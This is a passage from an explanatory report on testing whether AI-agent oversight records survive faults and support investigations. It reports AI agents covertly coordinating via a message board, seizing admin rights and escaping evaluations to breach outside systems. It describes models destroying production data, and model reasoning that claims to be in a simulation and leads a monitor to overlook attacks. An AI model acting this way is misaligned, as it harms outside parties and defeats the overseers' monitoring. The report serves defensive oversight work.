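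Nothing in the estimate indicated any of these failures. When the logs lost a fifth more of the hidden operations, for instance, the interval was barely wider, so an auditor would have seen a precise but wrong answer. Duplicate and forged entries are even more damaging. The interval contained the true number 9 percent of the time when Theodoro duplicated one line in twenty in all three logs, and never when the same share of lines was forged.

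An auditor therefore has to use the system's design to check that the conditions hold before trusting the estimate. A coverage map listing which program forwards each log would help, because two logs that share a forwarder will probably fail together. Theodoro's software can check a map for some of these problems, but it can't verify that the map is accurate.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check, and the supplier's agent would probably fail to meet it. In Theodoro's sessions, the end state showed 44 percent of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81 percent of those from the last, since agents had less time to overwrite late changes. The sessions began at different times, so an outage hit some near the start and others near the end, and the differences largely cancelled out. If all sessions began together and an outage took the first fifth of each, the estimate would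 be too low by about a third of the lost actions. An agent that works through its emails in a batch every two hours is much closer to this case.

All of this evidence comes from one author. The simulated tests covered more than one environment, but their only adversary was weak, a prompt asking the agent to make it look as if it had taken fewer actions. The main runs involved real losses of records, but they used one experimental set-up, with one short outage per run and no agent trying to hide its actions. Theodoro also designed the tasks so that the end state would hide about two fifths of the actions. The study is good evidence that the method can work, but poor evidence of how often a real company's logs would meet the conditions.

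#### Testing for shared failures

An auditor can state how strongly two logs might fail together, rather than assume they fail independently, and widen the interval to match. The usual measure is an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent logs. The number of events missing from both is the ordinary estimate multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1.5 would raise the supplier's figure from 20 to 30. After seeing the results, Theodoro tried an interval that allowed for ratios up to 1.5, and it contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. But the outage in the supplier's example corresponds to a ratio of 6, and an auditor who didn't know about the outage would have little reason to pick a number that high.

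Planted events can help here, because the tester knows about the ones that neither log recorded. Suppose the tester had spread 300 of them evenly through that week's 1,100 real events, and the logs missed them at the same rates as the real ones. About 245 would be in the agent's log and 218 in the database's log. About 33 would be in neither, more than twice the 15 or so expected if the logs failed independently. The supplier would then know that its logs tend to miss the same events, and that about 11 percent of the week's events were in neither log.

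## Breaking the recording system on purpose

An estimate made in a quiet month is a poor guide to how many records the supplier would lose if a disk filled up or a forwarding program got stuck. The supplier can wait for such a fault or cause one under controlled conditions, then count the records that survive. Engineers call causing faults deliberately a fault-injection drill or a chaos experiment.

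Over roughly three and a half hours on 14 November 2024, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, lost about 55 percent of the logs it should have sent to customers. A faulty configuration had left one program with an empty list of the customers who wanted logs. The company had designed the program to send everyone's logs in that case, rather than nobody's. The program sent about 40 times the intended volume, which brought down the buffering system behind it within five minutes. The company admitted that it had "neglected to regularly test" whether the broader system could handle the load, according to SC Media UK.

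### From chaos engineering to security logs

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a manifesto last revised in 2019, describes an experiment in four steps. Engineers first choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. They predict that it will stay the same whether or not they introduce a fault. They then cause a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a severed network connection, in one part of the system. Finally, they compare that part's output with the output of an undisturbed part. Any difference disproves the prediction and gives them something to repair. The manifesto also recommends automating the experiments, running them on live systems and limiting the harm they can do.

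A drill for a recording system should measure the share of known actions whose records reach the place where an investigator would look. The usual measures for most software, such as speed or error rate, are little use for oversight records, because the supplier's agent worked normally while its transcript disappeared.

In 2018, *Injecting chaos experiments into security log pipelines* proposed drills that deliberately disrupt security logging. Its questions for a team are how long it would take to notice that its logs had stopped, who would repair them, and what objective basis it has for its answers. The paper distinguishes these drills from red-teaming, in which testers try to reach sensitive resources without disrupting anything.

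One of the 2018 article's authors worked on ChaoSlingr, an early open-source tool from the US health company UnitedHealth Group. ChaoSlingr made unsafe changes in a company's own cloud accounts, such as opening a network port that should have stayed closed, to show the security team whether its firewall, logs and alerts responded. This resembles a planted test event because the logging system stays intact. The article goes further and proposes breaking the logging system too.

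### A drill for the refund agent

If the energy supplier wants to test what happens when its transcript store fills up, it should first write down a prediction with numbers. Otherwise, it could call almost any result a success. It might predict that the agent will change no bank details without a record while the store is full, and that an engineer will be paged within ten minutes.

A script then sends ten requests a minute for an hour, all about invented customers. The requests include look-ups, changes to bank details, ones that a clerk refuses, and emails with very long attachments. Before sending each request, the script saves the request's identifier and expected actions on a machine that the recording system can't reach.

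An agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, which would make the expected actions unreliable. Xu (2026) avoided this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by capturing 96 model responses and replaying them in every test. The supplier could capture and replay tool calls in the same way.

The supplier leaves everything working for the first 20 minutes. If records are already missing, the supplier has found a gap without breaking anything. A drill on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have ended then, because a message meant to trigger the classifiers would have left no verdict.

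The supplier then fills the drill's disk for 20 minutes. This disk is small and separate, so real transcripts are safe. In the last 20 minutes, the supplier frees the space and watches the recovery, because the store may reject the backlog or save some records twice once it has space again.

An independent checker compares the script's list with both the transcript store and the customer database. It needs the database because a missing transcript is harmless if the agent refused the request, but not if the agent carried it out. The supplier should first delete a record from a copy of the results to confirm the checker detects the deletion.

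The drill also needs conditions for stopping early. AWS recommends choosing measures of harm in advance and ending the experiment automatically when one of them crosses a threshold. The supplier might end the drill if a real customer's request fails or if the database's own log also stops recording entries. A timer on the affected machine should remove the fault even if the program controlling the drill has crashed.

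Suppose that of the 200 requests sent while the disk was full, 140 left a transcript, the agent refused 45, and the other 15 changed the database without leaving a transcript. Suppose also that the page arrived after 26 minutes, so both predictions were wrong. The supplier might find that the store confirms each transcript before writing it to disk. The supplier should repeat the drill with the same requests and timing after fixing this, and again after any major change to the recording system.

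### Choosing the faults

| Fault | How to cause it in a drill | How records could disappear unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | Fill a small disk that only the drill uses | The store still answers searches for old records while it rejects new ones |
| Stalled collector | Freeze the program instead of killing it | It still appears in the list of running programs while its cache overwrites the oldest entries |
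| Expired credential | Give the forwarder a login that expires halfway through | The store rejects every upload, and the forwarder retries until its queue overflows |
| Changed log format | Rename one field in the drill's records | The store accepts the records, but a search on the old field name misses them |
| Clock drift | Set one test machine's clock back by several weeks | Records fall outside the dates an investigator searches, or a retention rule deletes them early |
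| Flag that disables recording | Set it for one test workload | The program keeps sending heartbeats but no records |

Freezing a program is a different test from killing it. A killed program drops its connections, so other programs usually detect the failure quickly. When Shaw froze a database, its connections stayed open and its own time limits stopped working, because the frozen database could not enforce them.

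A changed format or a wrong clock may leave every record intact but hard to find. The checker should therefore search by customer and date, as an investigator would, as well as by the identifiers it already has.

### Scoring loss and discovery separately

A drill should answer two questions: did the system lose a record, and did anyone learn of the fault?

| | Someone learned of it | Nobody learned of it |
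|---|---|---|
| No records lost | The recording and the alarm both worked | A buffer absorbed the fault, but a longer fault might cause a loss |
| Records lost | Staff can look for copies elsewhere before those expire | The system has a latent gap |

A single pass-or-fail grade would hide the top-right result. Microsoft's log collectors were in that position in September 2024 until their caches filled and they began to lose records permanently.

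It makes sense to count a fault as discovered only if a particular person knew which records were at risk and since when. A disk warning in a channel with 400 other warnings shouldn't count. The staff on call should not know the date of the drill, but somebody in charge has to, so that the company can tell the drill from a real incident.

### Thirteen faults and no lost decisions

Shaw applied many of these ideas to Oathpost, the system described earlier that checks each tool call against an organisation's rules and adds its decision to a hash chain. Oathpost answers only after its database confirms that the entry is saved. If it can't record the decision, it returns an error.

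A setting for the agent's role determines what happens after an error. Under fail-closed, the agent's software refuses the call. Under fail-open, it runs the call, but first saves a "gap marker" in a local file to show that the call went ahead without a decision.

Shaw tested 13 faults. He stopped, killed and froze the database, cut or slowed the network to it, and filled its storage. He also killed Oathpost, and killed or froze the two other programs it depends on, a rule engine and a cache. In each run, he sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Most faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. He did five runs for each fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70.

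After each run, a checker tested whether every decision the requesting program had received had exactly one matching entry in the chain. It also looked for entries that matched no request. The checker could detect a loss, since it had found missing decisions in all five runs of Shaw's deliberately weakened version.

In the 70 main runs, Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions, and every one had exactly one record. It refused another 29,166 requests, and 1,668 got no answer. When the storage filled up, Oathpost kept working for a few seconds until it had used the last 512 kilobytes, then refused all requests. It recovered within about a second after Shaw freed the space.

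When the cache of recent call counts failed, Oathpost continued without it for fail-open roles. It marked the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed, so an auditor would know that those checks never ran.

Shaw warns against treating the 125,112 decisions as independent tests, because most of the danger falls within a fraction of a second of each fault. He killed the database in only five runs, and five clean results are compatible with a loss in up to 45 percent of such crashes. The design gives a better reason for confidence, because the code can't produce an answer until the database confirms the record. But Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, with one fault at a time and no power cuts, and he built both Oathpost and the checker.

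### The cost in speed and refused actions

Shaw measured a median response time of 28 milliseconds at 20 decisions a second, with recording taking up about 45 percent of the server's time. That delay is again small next to a model's own response time. The tighter limit is on how many agents can share a chain, because Oathpost must add entries to it one at a time.

One customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second while 99 percent of answers arrived within half a second. If each agent makes a tool call every five seconds, that is enough for about 290 agents. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would have needed about four times that capacity. Separate chains can work in parallel, so a large operator could divide its agents among several chains.

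A distant database can also slow the service. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between Oathpost and its database, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second, although the agents requested 30.

Weaker recording would have gained little speed here, because waiting for the disk took only 2.5 of the roughly 13 milliseconds that each entry occupied the chain. The disk made far more difference in a simpler prototype described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026). One of the prototype's modes answers before the record is safely on disk and marks the receipt to show this. According to Shaw, this mode handled 27,193 requests a second, compared with about 242 when the prototype saved each record to disk first. However, a system that answers before saving anything cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

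Shaw also made 17,810 calls through the software that agents use, to test how many actions would be refused. In the runs with a fault, that software refused 364 of 6,163 fail-closed calls, about 6 percent, and none ran without a recorded permission. Every fail-open call ran, and 103 of them left only a gap marker. Oathpost's default is fail-open, so an organisation has to change the setting to get the stronger guarantee.

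### Losing records under heavy load

A working recording system can also lose records when the machine is busy. Besides the agent's transcript, investigators often want the operating system's log of system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. This log can show which files and programs a process opened. An agent that compiles software or searches thousands of files can generate system calls very quickly.

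In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) ran programs whose system calls they could count in advance and checked how many appeared in the logs. On a test that imitates a mail server, two research tools lost most of the events: CamFlow lost about 66 percent and ProvBPF about 98 percent. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only when the researchers slowed the test to about a third of its normal speed. Linux's own audit system, auditd, lost no events, but it made the programs five to eight times slower.

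The researchers' own tool, eAudit, lost nothing even at about 17 million calls a second. They traced much of the difference to how often a tool hands over its records. Putting one record in the shared buffer takes about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that stores it takes another 2.9. A tool that does both for every call can handle only a few hundred thousand calls a second. eAudit collects 100 records before each handover and wakes the storage program once every eight handovers, which cuts the average time for these steps to about 0.01 microseconds per call. With batching switched off, eAudit lost more than half of the events in many tests.

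Batching is risky because an attacker who takes over the machine can erase any records still in memory. Sekar and colleagues therefore made eAudit send records of the most important calls immediately, such as those that start a program or change a user's privileges. eAudit typically had a few hundred records waiting, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the older tools.

They had designed eAudit themselves, so an independent test was valuable. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, August 2026) reported one, in which eAudit again lost no events. The four other tools tested lost 90 to 100 percent of events in most workloads. Those tools also build a graph of how files and programs affect one another, a step eAudit leaves for later.

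The evidence on Linux's audit system is mixed. One of the four tools that Houssel and colleagues tested relies on it, and that tool lost 91 to 99 percent of events. *Ellipsis* (2022) found that the audit system lost events whenever a drone's control task ran more than 100 times a second, even with a buffer of 50,000 entries. Settings may explain part of the difference between these results, since Linux can either make a program wait when the audit buffer is full or discard the record. An organisation should therefore test its own settings at the busiest hour it expects. For the supplier, that is when the agent starts a batch of emails.

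### When to refuse and when to carry on

An advantage of fail-closed recording is that it makes ordinary work depend on the record. If the agent can't change a customer's bank details without saving a record, customers and clerks will complain when recording breaks, and somebody will investigate.

The disadvantage is that a full disk can stop the business. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal uses both approaches in the gateway that connects its staff and applications to more than 100 AI models. If the gateway can't check a request against its access or data-protection rules, it refuses the request. If the service that collects metrics fails, requests continue. That is defensible for a system that also carries more than 2,000 customer phone calls at a time.

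PayPal's experience also shows why fail-open recording needs testing. At first, the gateway queued its usage records in memory and silently lost them when the queue was full, retries ran out, a machine shut down, or a user disconnected early. PayPal moved the records to a log that the gateway writes for every connection, so a gateway crash should lose only a few seconds of entries. But the gateway software then discarded the fields that its control service had added, such as the user's identity, because nobody had put them on a list of permitted data. PayPal found this fault only through an end-to-end test with the real software.

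Refusing to act works only if the system saves the required record before it acts. Xu tested an agent system that enters each action in a ledger before sending it to its target, but saves evidence of the action only afterwards. When Xu made the evidence-saving step fail, 75 of 100 actions ended up unresolved. The system did not mark them as complete, but it was too late to prevent them. The ledger still listed them as unfinished, so staff would at least know which ones to check.

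Xu's full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of a simple fail-open version. Recording accounts for only part of that slowdown, because the full system also prevented repeated actions and recovered from crashes. A version with saved permissions and an ordinary log ran at about half speed, and one that only refused unauthorised actions had no measurable slowdown.

An attacker who can fill the disk can stop a fail-closed agent, and one who can overload the log can act unrecorded through a fail-open agent. Sekar and colleagues warn that attackers may wait for a busy period or create one.

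The choice should therefore depend on the action. A change to bank details can usually wait an hour, so the supplier should refuse any change it can't record. If a customer reports a gas leak, the agent should pass the message on at once and leave a gap marker. Stopping a misbehaving agent shouldn't require a working log either. Shaw describes another recorder, Tracekit, that already lets operators make this choice for each type of tool.

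### What a drill can damage or miss

Filling a disk or freezing a collector can destroy real evidence. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors experimenting on live systems because test systems behave differently. This is risky for oversight records because a lost transcript can't be recreated the way a failed web page can be reloaded. It is safer to run the drill first with the live software and settings on a separate store, and move to one live workload only after it succeeds. Before that move, staff should copy any records waiting in caches and check whether a current investigation needs them.

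A drill on a live workload also creates a blind period. Twenty minutes a month adds up to four hours a year, which seems worthwhile if the drills reveal an alarm that would have stayed silent for weeks. The supplier can reduce the risk by keeping the database's own log running and postponing changes to bank details until the drill is over.

The program that runs the drill is a more lasting danger, because it can switch off recording. OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's security sensors among the secrets they read, and a similar agent could find the login for this program. That login should work only during the drill and only on the chosen workload. The record of the drill should go to a system the program can't affect.

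A third objection is that people test only the faults they can imagine. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have expected a collector to jam because it received a new address during an upload. But testers could have discovered the consequences without guessing the cause, by freezing the part of the collector that uploads records. Its cache would have filled and overwritten the oldest entries in the same way. Many causes can make records stop, arrive late, lose fields or become hard to find, so it makes sense to design drills around these effects.

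Combinations of faults are harder to cover with drills. Cloudflare lost its logs because one misconfigured system overloaded another that was also misconfigured, and a drill that introduced one fault at a time could have missed this. Drills also test only recorders that already exist, so a drill would not have revealed the unlogged agents on Anthropic's cluster.

These measurements come from benchmarks, small test systems and a payment company, and none comes from a developer of the most capable AI models. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring is the nearest equivalent, but its purpose was to find weaknesses an adversary could use, not to count how many transcripts survive a full disk. OpenAI's automated probers could produce such counts if they check the records as well as the controls. To let outsiders judge its recording system, a developer would need to publish how many planted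 actions it ran under each fault, how many records it lost, and how long its staff took to notice the loss.

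## Rehearsing an incident investigation

An organisation can test whether its transcripts are usable by having people investigate a run before a customer or regulator asks about it. A drill can show that every transcript survived a full disk, but the transcripts might still lack a field needed to explain a disputed refund, or be filed under session numbers that the investigators don't have.

### Discussion and reconstruction

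Security teams often rehearse with a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, which tests people's decisions. A facilitator describes an unfolding incident, and the participants say what they would do, whom they would call and who may shut a system down. A reconstruction exercise tests the stored records by requiring investigators to explain a past or staged run from those records alone.

Suppose the energy supplier holds a discussion exercise about the refund case. The facilitator, reading from a script, tells the staff that the transcript shows the agent following an instruction in a PDF. Within ten minutes they decide to suspend the agent, warn the customer and search for other copies of the PDF. These are good decisions, and the supplier would count the exercise as a success, but nobody had to open the store, so nobody discovered that there was no transcript.

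The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two discussion exercises on AI incidents in June and September 2024, with companies, other federal agencies and international participants. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises aimed to identify what information participants should share about AI incidents beyond what they would share about conventional cyber incidents, and how government and industry should work together. The lessons went into a January 2025 playbook on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents.

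None of these aims required participants to retrieve a real log. A company could follow the playbook, know whom to call, and still find that it had never stored the prompt it wanted to share.

Whenever a participant says "we would check the log", the facilitator can stop the exercise and ask that person to open the log for a real run from last month. This adds some evidence to the discussion. Each check covers only one record, but it takes a few minutes and needs no extra people.

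### A protocol for reconstruction

A full reconstruction exercise needs more preparation:

1. Choose a run that the investigators know nothing about. Someone else writes down what happened and seals the account.
2. Fix the questions before anyone opens a record.
3. Allow stored records only. The investigators may not rerun the agent or ask the engineer who built it.
4. Set a time limit.
5. Have the investigators mark each answer as recorded, inferred or unavailable.
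6. Open the sealed account and compare.

A staged run gives the best sealed account, because the tester knows who asked for what. But an investigation that starts the next day can't reveal that the supplier deletes transcripts after 30 days, so the tester should wait about as long as a real complaint would take to arrive, which was six weeks in the refund case. The staff who maintain the logs shouldn't know about the run, because they may then check the logs more carefully than usual.

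A past run chosen at random is more representative, but there may be nobody who knows everything that happened in it. The sealed account then has to come from other sources, such as the database's log and a clerk's memory, and may leave some questions unanswered.

The questions need to be set in advance because investigators tend to drift towards those they can answer from the records. After an hour with a log that has no field for approvals, they can easily stop asking about approvals.

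Investigators in the rehearsal cannot call the engineer, because in a real investigation the engineer may have left the company or may misremember. A real investigator would certainly call, so the rehearsal's investigators can hold that interview after they hand in their answers. The supplier will then know which answers depend on one person's memory.

#### Recorded or inferred

The distinction between recorded and inferred answers matters most for a model's reasoning text. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It wrote that the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of a simulation. The evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning.

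In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had taken the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and had edited it to make it clearer that the internet was real. They then restarted the model from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed unless the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model single tool results from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

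The protocol counts "the model wrote that this was a simulation" as a recorded answer and "the model believed that this was a simulation" as an inferred one. Anthropic needed the original model and weeks of experiments to test the inference, and an investigator with only stored records can't run those experiments.

### A worked example

On 3 March, a tester at the energy supplier creates an invented customer and emails the agent a long PDF with an instruction to change that customer's bank details. The agent makes the change after a clerk approves it. In mid-April, two investigators receive the customer's name and the approximate date, and have four hours to answer eight questions.

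| Question | Investigators' answer | Mark | Sealed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent change, and when? | The account for refunds, at 10:41 on 3 March | Recorded | Correct |
| What was the old account number? | None | Unavailable | In the tester's notes |
| What prompted the change? | A request from the customer in a chat that morning | Inferred | Wrong: the PDF |
| What text did the model receive? | None | Unavailable | The email and the PDF |
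| Which model version ran? | The one introduced in February | Inferred | Correct |
| Did a clerk approve the change? | No | Inferred | Wrong: a clerk did |
| Did a monitor check it? | Yes, and it raised no warning | Recorded | Correct |
| Did the agent change anything else in that run? | None | Unavailable | It did not |

The investigators answered five of the eight questions (63 percent), but only three answers were correct (38 percent) and only two came straight from a record (25 percent). Without the sealed account, the supplier might have reported the 63 percent figure and concluded that the customer had asked for the change.

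The next step is to trace each weak answer to its cause. The forwarder had discarded the transcript because of the long PDF. This left the questions about the model's input and other changes unanswered, and led to the wrong answer about what prompted the change. The database had overwritten the old account number. The clerk's approval was in the ticketing system, but under a ticket number that the investigators could not link to the customer. The supplier can therefore make three of the questions answerable by fixing the forwarder, and another by adding the customer number to each ticket.

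An exercise like this works well for finding gaps that affect every run of a certain kind, but finding rare gaps this way takes a lot of work. If a fault affects one run in ten, the supplier would have to reconstruct 29 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected run. At eight working hours per run, that would take 232 hours. Nightly reconciliation or planted events would probably find such a fault with much less work.

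In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Alan Winfield and colleagues planned similar rehearsals for social robots, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators in mock accidents. They also proposed fitting the robots with an "ethical black box", a data recorder modelled on those in aircraft. The investigators could then compare the recorder's data with what people in the room had seen. An agent that changes a database entry at night usually has no witnesses, so its investigators depend more heavily on the records.

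### Scoring how much can be reconstructed

In several 2026 papers, one independent researcher, Oleg Solozobov, tries to measure how much of an agent's decision an outsider could reconstruct. He also wrote the software that does the scoring.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that people often assume that if a log exists, they can use it to answer their question. The paper instead proposes checking seven items for each decision: the inputs, the policy that applied, who acted and on whose authority, what the agent's settings allowed, its reasoning, its action, and the state afterwards. Each item scores 1 if the evidence is complete, 0.5 if it is partial, and 0 if it is missing. The overall score is the average of the seven.

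Solozobov applied this to public accounts of three incidents:

- In July 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database.
- In August 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported on a forum that its agent had issued a command to delete the user's home directory.
- In February 2026, a session with Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, along with two and a half years of student submissions. The operator recovered the data from backups held by AWS.

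All three incidents scored 57.1 percent. The public accounts identified the actor and the action, and gave partial evidence of the inputs and the state afterwards. They did not include the policy that applied or what the agent's settings allowed. Twenty synthetic traces of the same general type, in which a single agent works across several systems, averaged 71.1 percent.

#### What the 14-point gap measures

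The gap does little to show that real incidents leave worse evidence than test data, because the three incidents received identical marks on every item and so amount to little more than one observation. The score also depends on which kinds of evidence an account contains, not on how reliable the account is, so a public statement from Replit's chief executive scored the same as an anonymous forum post.

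The synthetic traces also had a built-in advantage because Solozobov's generator always supplied a snapshot of the agent's settings, which the public accounts lacked. The snapshot is one of seven items, so it is worth 14.3 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. That is enough to explain the gap, though differences in other items could have cancelled out.

Another weakness is that every public account received full marks for reasoning, though none revealed the model's reasoning. Solozobov argues that an auditor can instead use the inputs the model had, the limits on it and the actions open to it, but the accounts lacked much of that information too. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Solozobov gives hidden reasoning no marks, which lowers the Replit incident's score to 42.9 percent. The same change would lower the synthetic traces' score to about 57 percent,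 leaving the gap between the two scores unchanged.

These scores describe only what a member of the public could learn. Replit may hold complete records of the permissions and prompts for its incident, or it may hold none. Solozobov would need access to an operator's records to test them, and the paper excludes production traces because their owners could not share them. It presents its results as a demonstration that the method runs and does not claim that they describe agents in general.

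#### Comparing agent software

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* also compares six widely used agent toolkits and trace formats, which scored between 42.9 and 85.7 percent. All six recorded what the agent did, but none provided the model's underlying reasoning in a form that counted. Three had no record of the policy that applied.

These scores are a poor basis for choosing a supplier, because each comes from a single example written by hand to demonstrate Solozobov's software, and a different example or setting might have changed it. The pattern is still useful for writing the fixed questions in a reconstruction exercise, since a log that lists every action can easily omit the rule that was supposed to govern them.

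A third paper, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), shows how a total score can mislead. Solozobov scored four traces on twelve items, such as the model version, the agent's permissions and the identity of any monitor. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. Two public traces scored 0.458, but one did not identify any monitor or scorer and the other had an incomplete record of messages and tool calls, so an investigator would need to fix different problems in each. The coding trace had three items marked as fully present, but only one came from the trace itself. The scoring software or its operator supplied the other two.

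The same paper contains a more practical check that needs no scale. Every risky tool call in a run must have a score from an identified monitor. In one invented example, a payments agent makes three risky calls and the monitor scores only one, so the check fails and lists the two unscored calls, a transfer and a deletion. An organisation can apply this check to any stored run to find the risky calls that no identified monitor scored, but it can't use the check to tell whether the monitor's judgement was right.

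### Near misses as free rehearsals

Rehearsing with a near miss takes less preparation than staging a run, and it uses a real run, real records and often a real fault. OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI, the responders traced the scanning to an evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory, the package repository, to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

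A week later, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. After finding that agents had taken control of it, the responders closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

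Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The warnings were less clear at the time. The agents' task was to exploit software, so some scanning may have seemed normal.

Even so, OpenAI's staff could have used a short reconstruction on 27 June to ask how long the agents had used the message board, what they had gained access to, and whether anyone had seen this before. The agents had used the board since 12 May and had held administrator rights since the evening of 26 June, and someone had seen this a month earlier. OpenAI later included these facts in its timeline, so evidence for them survived, though its staff might not have found all of it in an afternoon.

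One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but the information did not reach the people who could have connected the two. On Anthropic's cluster, by contrast, there was no monitoring record to find. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons, which may now matter outside the company because, according to Axios, several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

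OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause an evaluation. It also expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from its monitors of reasoning text is false. A rule like that would probably have stopped the evaluation in June, because the responders had confirmed that the scanning was real.

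#### A standing question for every review

Organisations can learn more from near misses by asking in every review which record they lacked. The record may never have existed, staff may not have found it in time, or it may never have reached the person making the decision. The supplier should enter the gap in the coverage map, with the name of someone who will fix it and a date for testing the fix.

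A rule that requires a review only after harm would have excluded the alert of 27 June. A better trigger is any confirmed case of an agent doing something its operators did not expect, even if they decide to let it continue. This trigger will still miss whatever nobody noticed, so near misses can't replace runs chosen at random.

### Replaying past incidents through current monitors

An organisation can also use stored transcripts to test whether its current monitors would have caught a past incident. OpenAI ran transcripts from the Hugging Face attack through a model it offers to customers that reviews risky tool calls before they run. It found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate.

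In September 2026, Anthropic published more detailed results from replaying three of its incidents through two systems. The first is auto mode, a Claude Code feature that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic had not built it for this specific failure. The second is an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

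| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package | 66 percent | Flagged about 1 percent of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | 55 percent | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
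| An internal research model attacked outside systems | 7 percent | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

These percentages are per action, so they don't directly give the chance of stopping an attack. Auto mode prompts the user to step in after it blocks three actions in a row. If blocks were independent, a given run of three actions would trigger this prompt 29 percent of the time for Mythos 5, but only about once in 3,000 times for the research model. Real blocks probably come in clusters, so these figures are rough, but they suggest how much less protection auto mode offered in the third case.

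Most surprisingly, the offline monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when given only the instructions, tool calls and results. Anthropic attributes the difference to the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted.

Monitors should not ignore reasoning, because in the research model's incident it was the only part of the transcript that the monitor flagged. An organisation that replays incidents should therefore run each one with and without the reasoning text. To do this, its log must store the reasoning separately from the actions.

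The research model's case also clearly shows which record was missing, a list of permitted targets. Anthropic suggests that the monitor missed the harmful actions because the transcript alone made it hard to tell that they had harmed anyone. None of the prompts in the incidents stated which systems were part of the exercise. If the evaluation had included a list of permitted targets in each run's records, a simple program could have compared it with the addresses the agent contacted.

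Even with complete records, a replay cannot show how an agent would have responded to a block, because the rest of the stored transcript stays the same. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting its models from the point of a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action, which auto mode blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. The tests were small, and Anthropic did not establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

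Replays also favour monitors that developers built after studying the incident. Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch these attacks, but it designed them after incidents of this kind to detect models escaping their test environments, so this result is less informative than the one for auto mode.

#### Finding the incidents to replay

An organisation can replay only the incidents it has found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Under a 30-day retention rule, that transcript would have been deleted about six months before staff found it.

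Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The four known incidents were a small test of the search, which found all of them. That result is still consistent with the search missing up to 53 percent of such incidents, by the same calculation used for planted test events. The search's designers also knew about all four in advance. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by hiding a few dozen staged break-ins among the transcripts, without telling the designers what they look like, and counting how many the search finds.

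## Testing whether records can be produced for an audit

Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it had to gather transcripts for an outsider, METR. In an audit-readiness test, someone deliberately makes this kind of request, asking for records as an auditor or regulator would, and scores whether staff produce them complete, correct and on time. Unlike a reconstruction exercise, in which investigators try to explain a single run, an audit request may cover hundreds of runs, and staff have to show that they found them all.

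### Two directions of an audit sample

Financial auditors check sales in two directions. To catch invented sales, they pick entries in the company's ledger and look for the delivery notes behind them, which is called vouching. To catch sales that the company left out, they pick delivery notes and look for the ledger entries, which is called tracing.

Auditors can test AI records in both directions. Suppose an auditor at the energy supplier draws 60 transcripts in which the agent reports changing a customer's bank details, and looks for each change in the database. The auditor then draws 60 changes from the database's log and looks for the matching transcripts.

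| Sample | What the auditor looks for | Found | Problem revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
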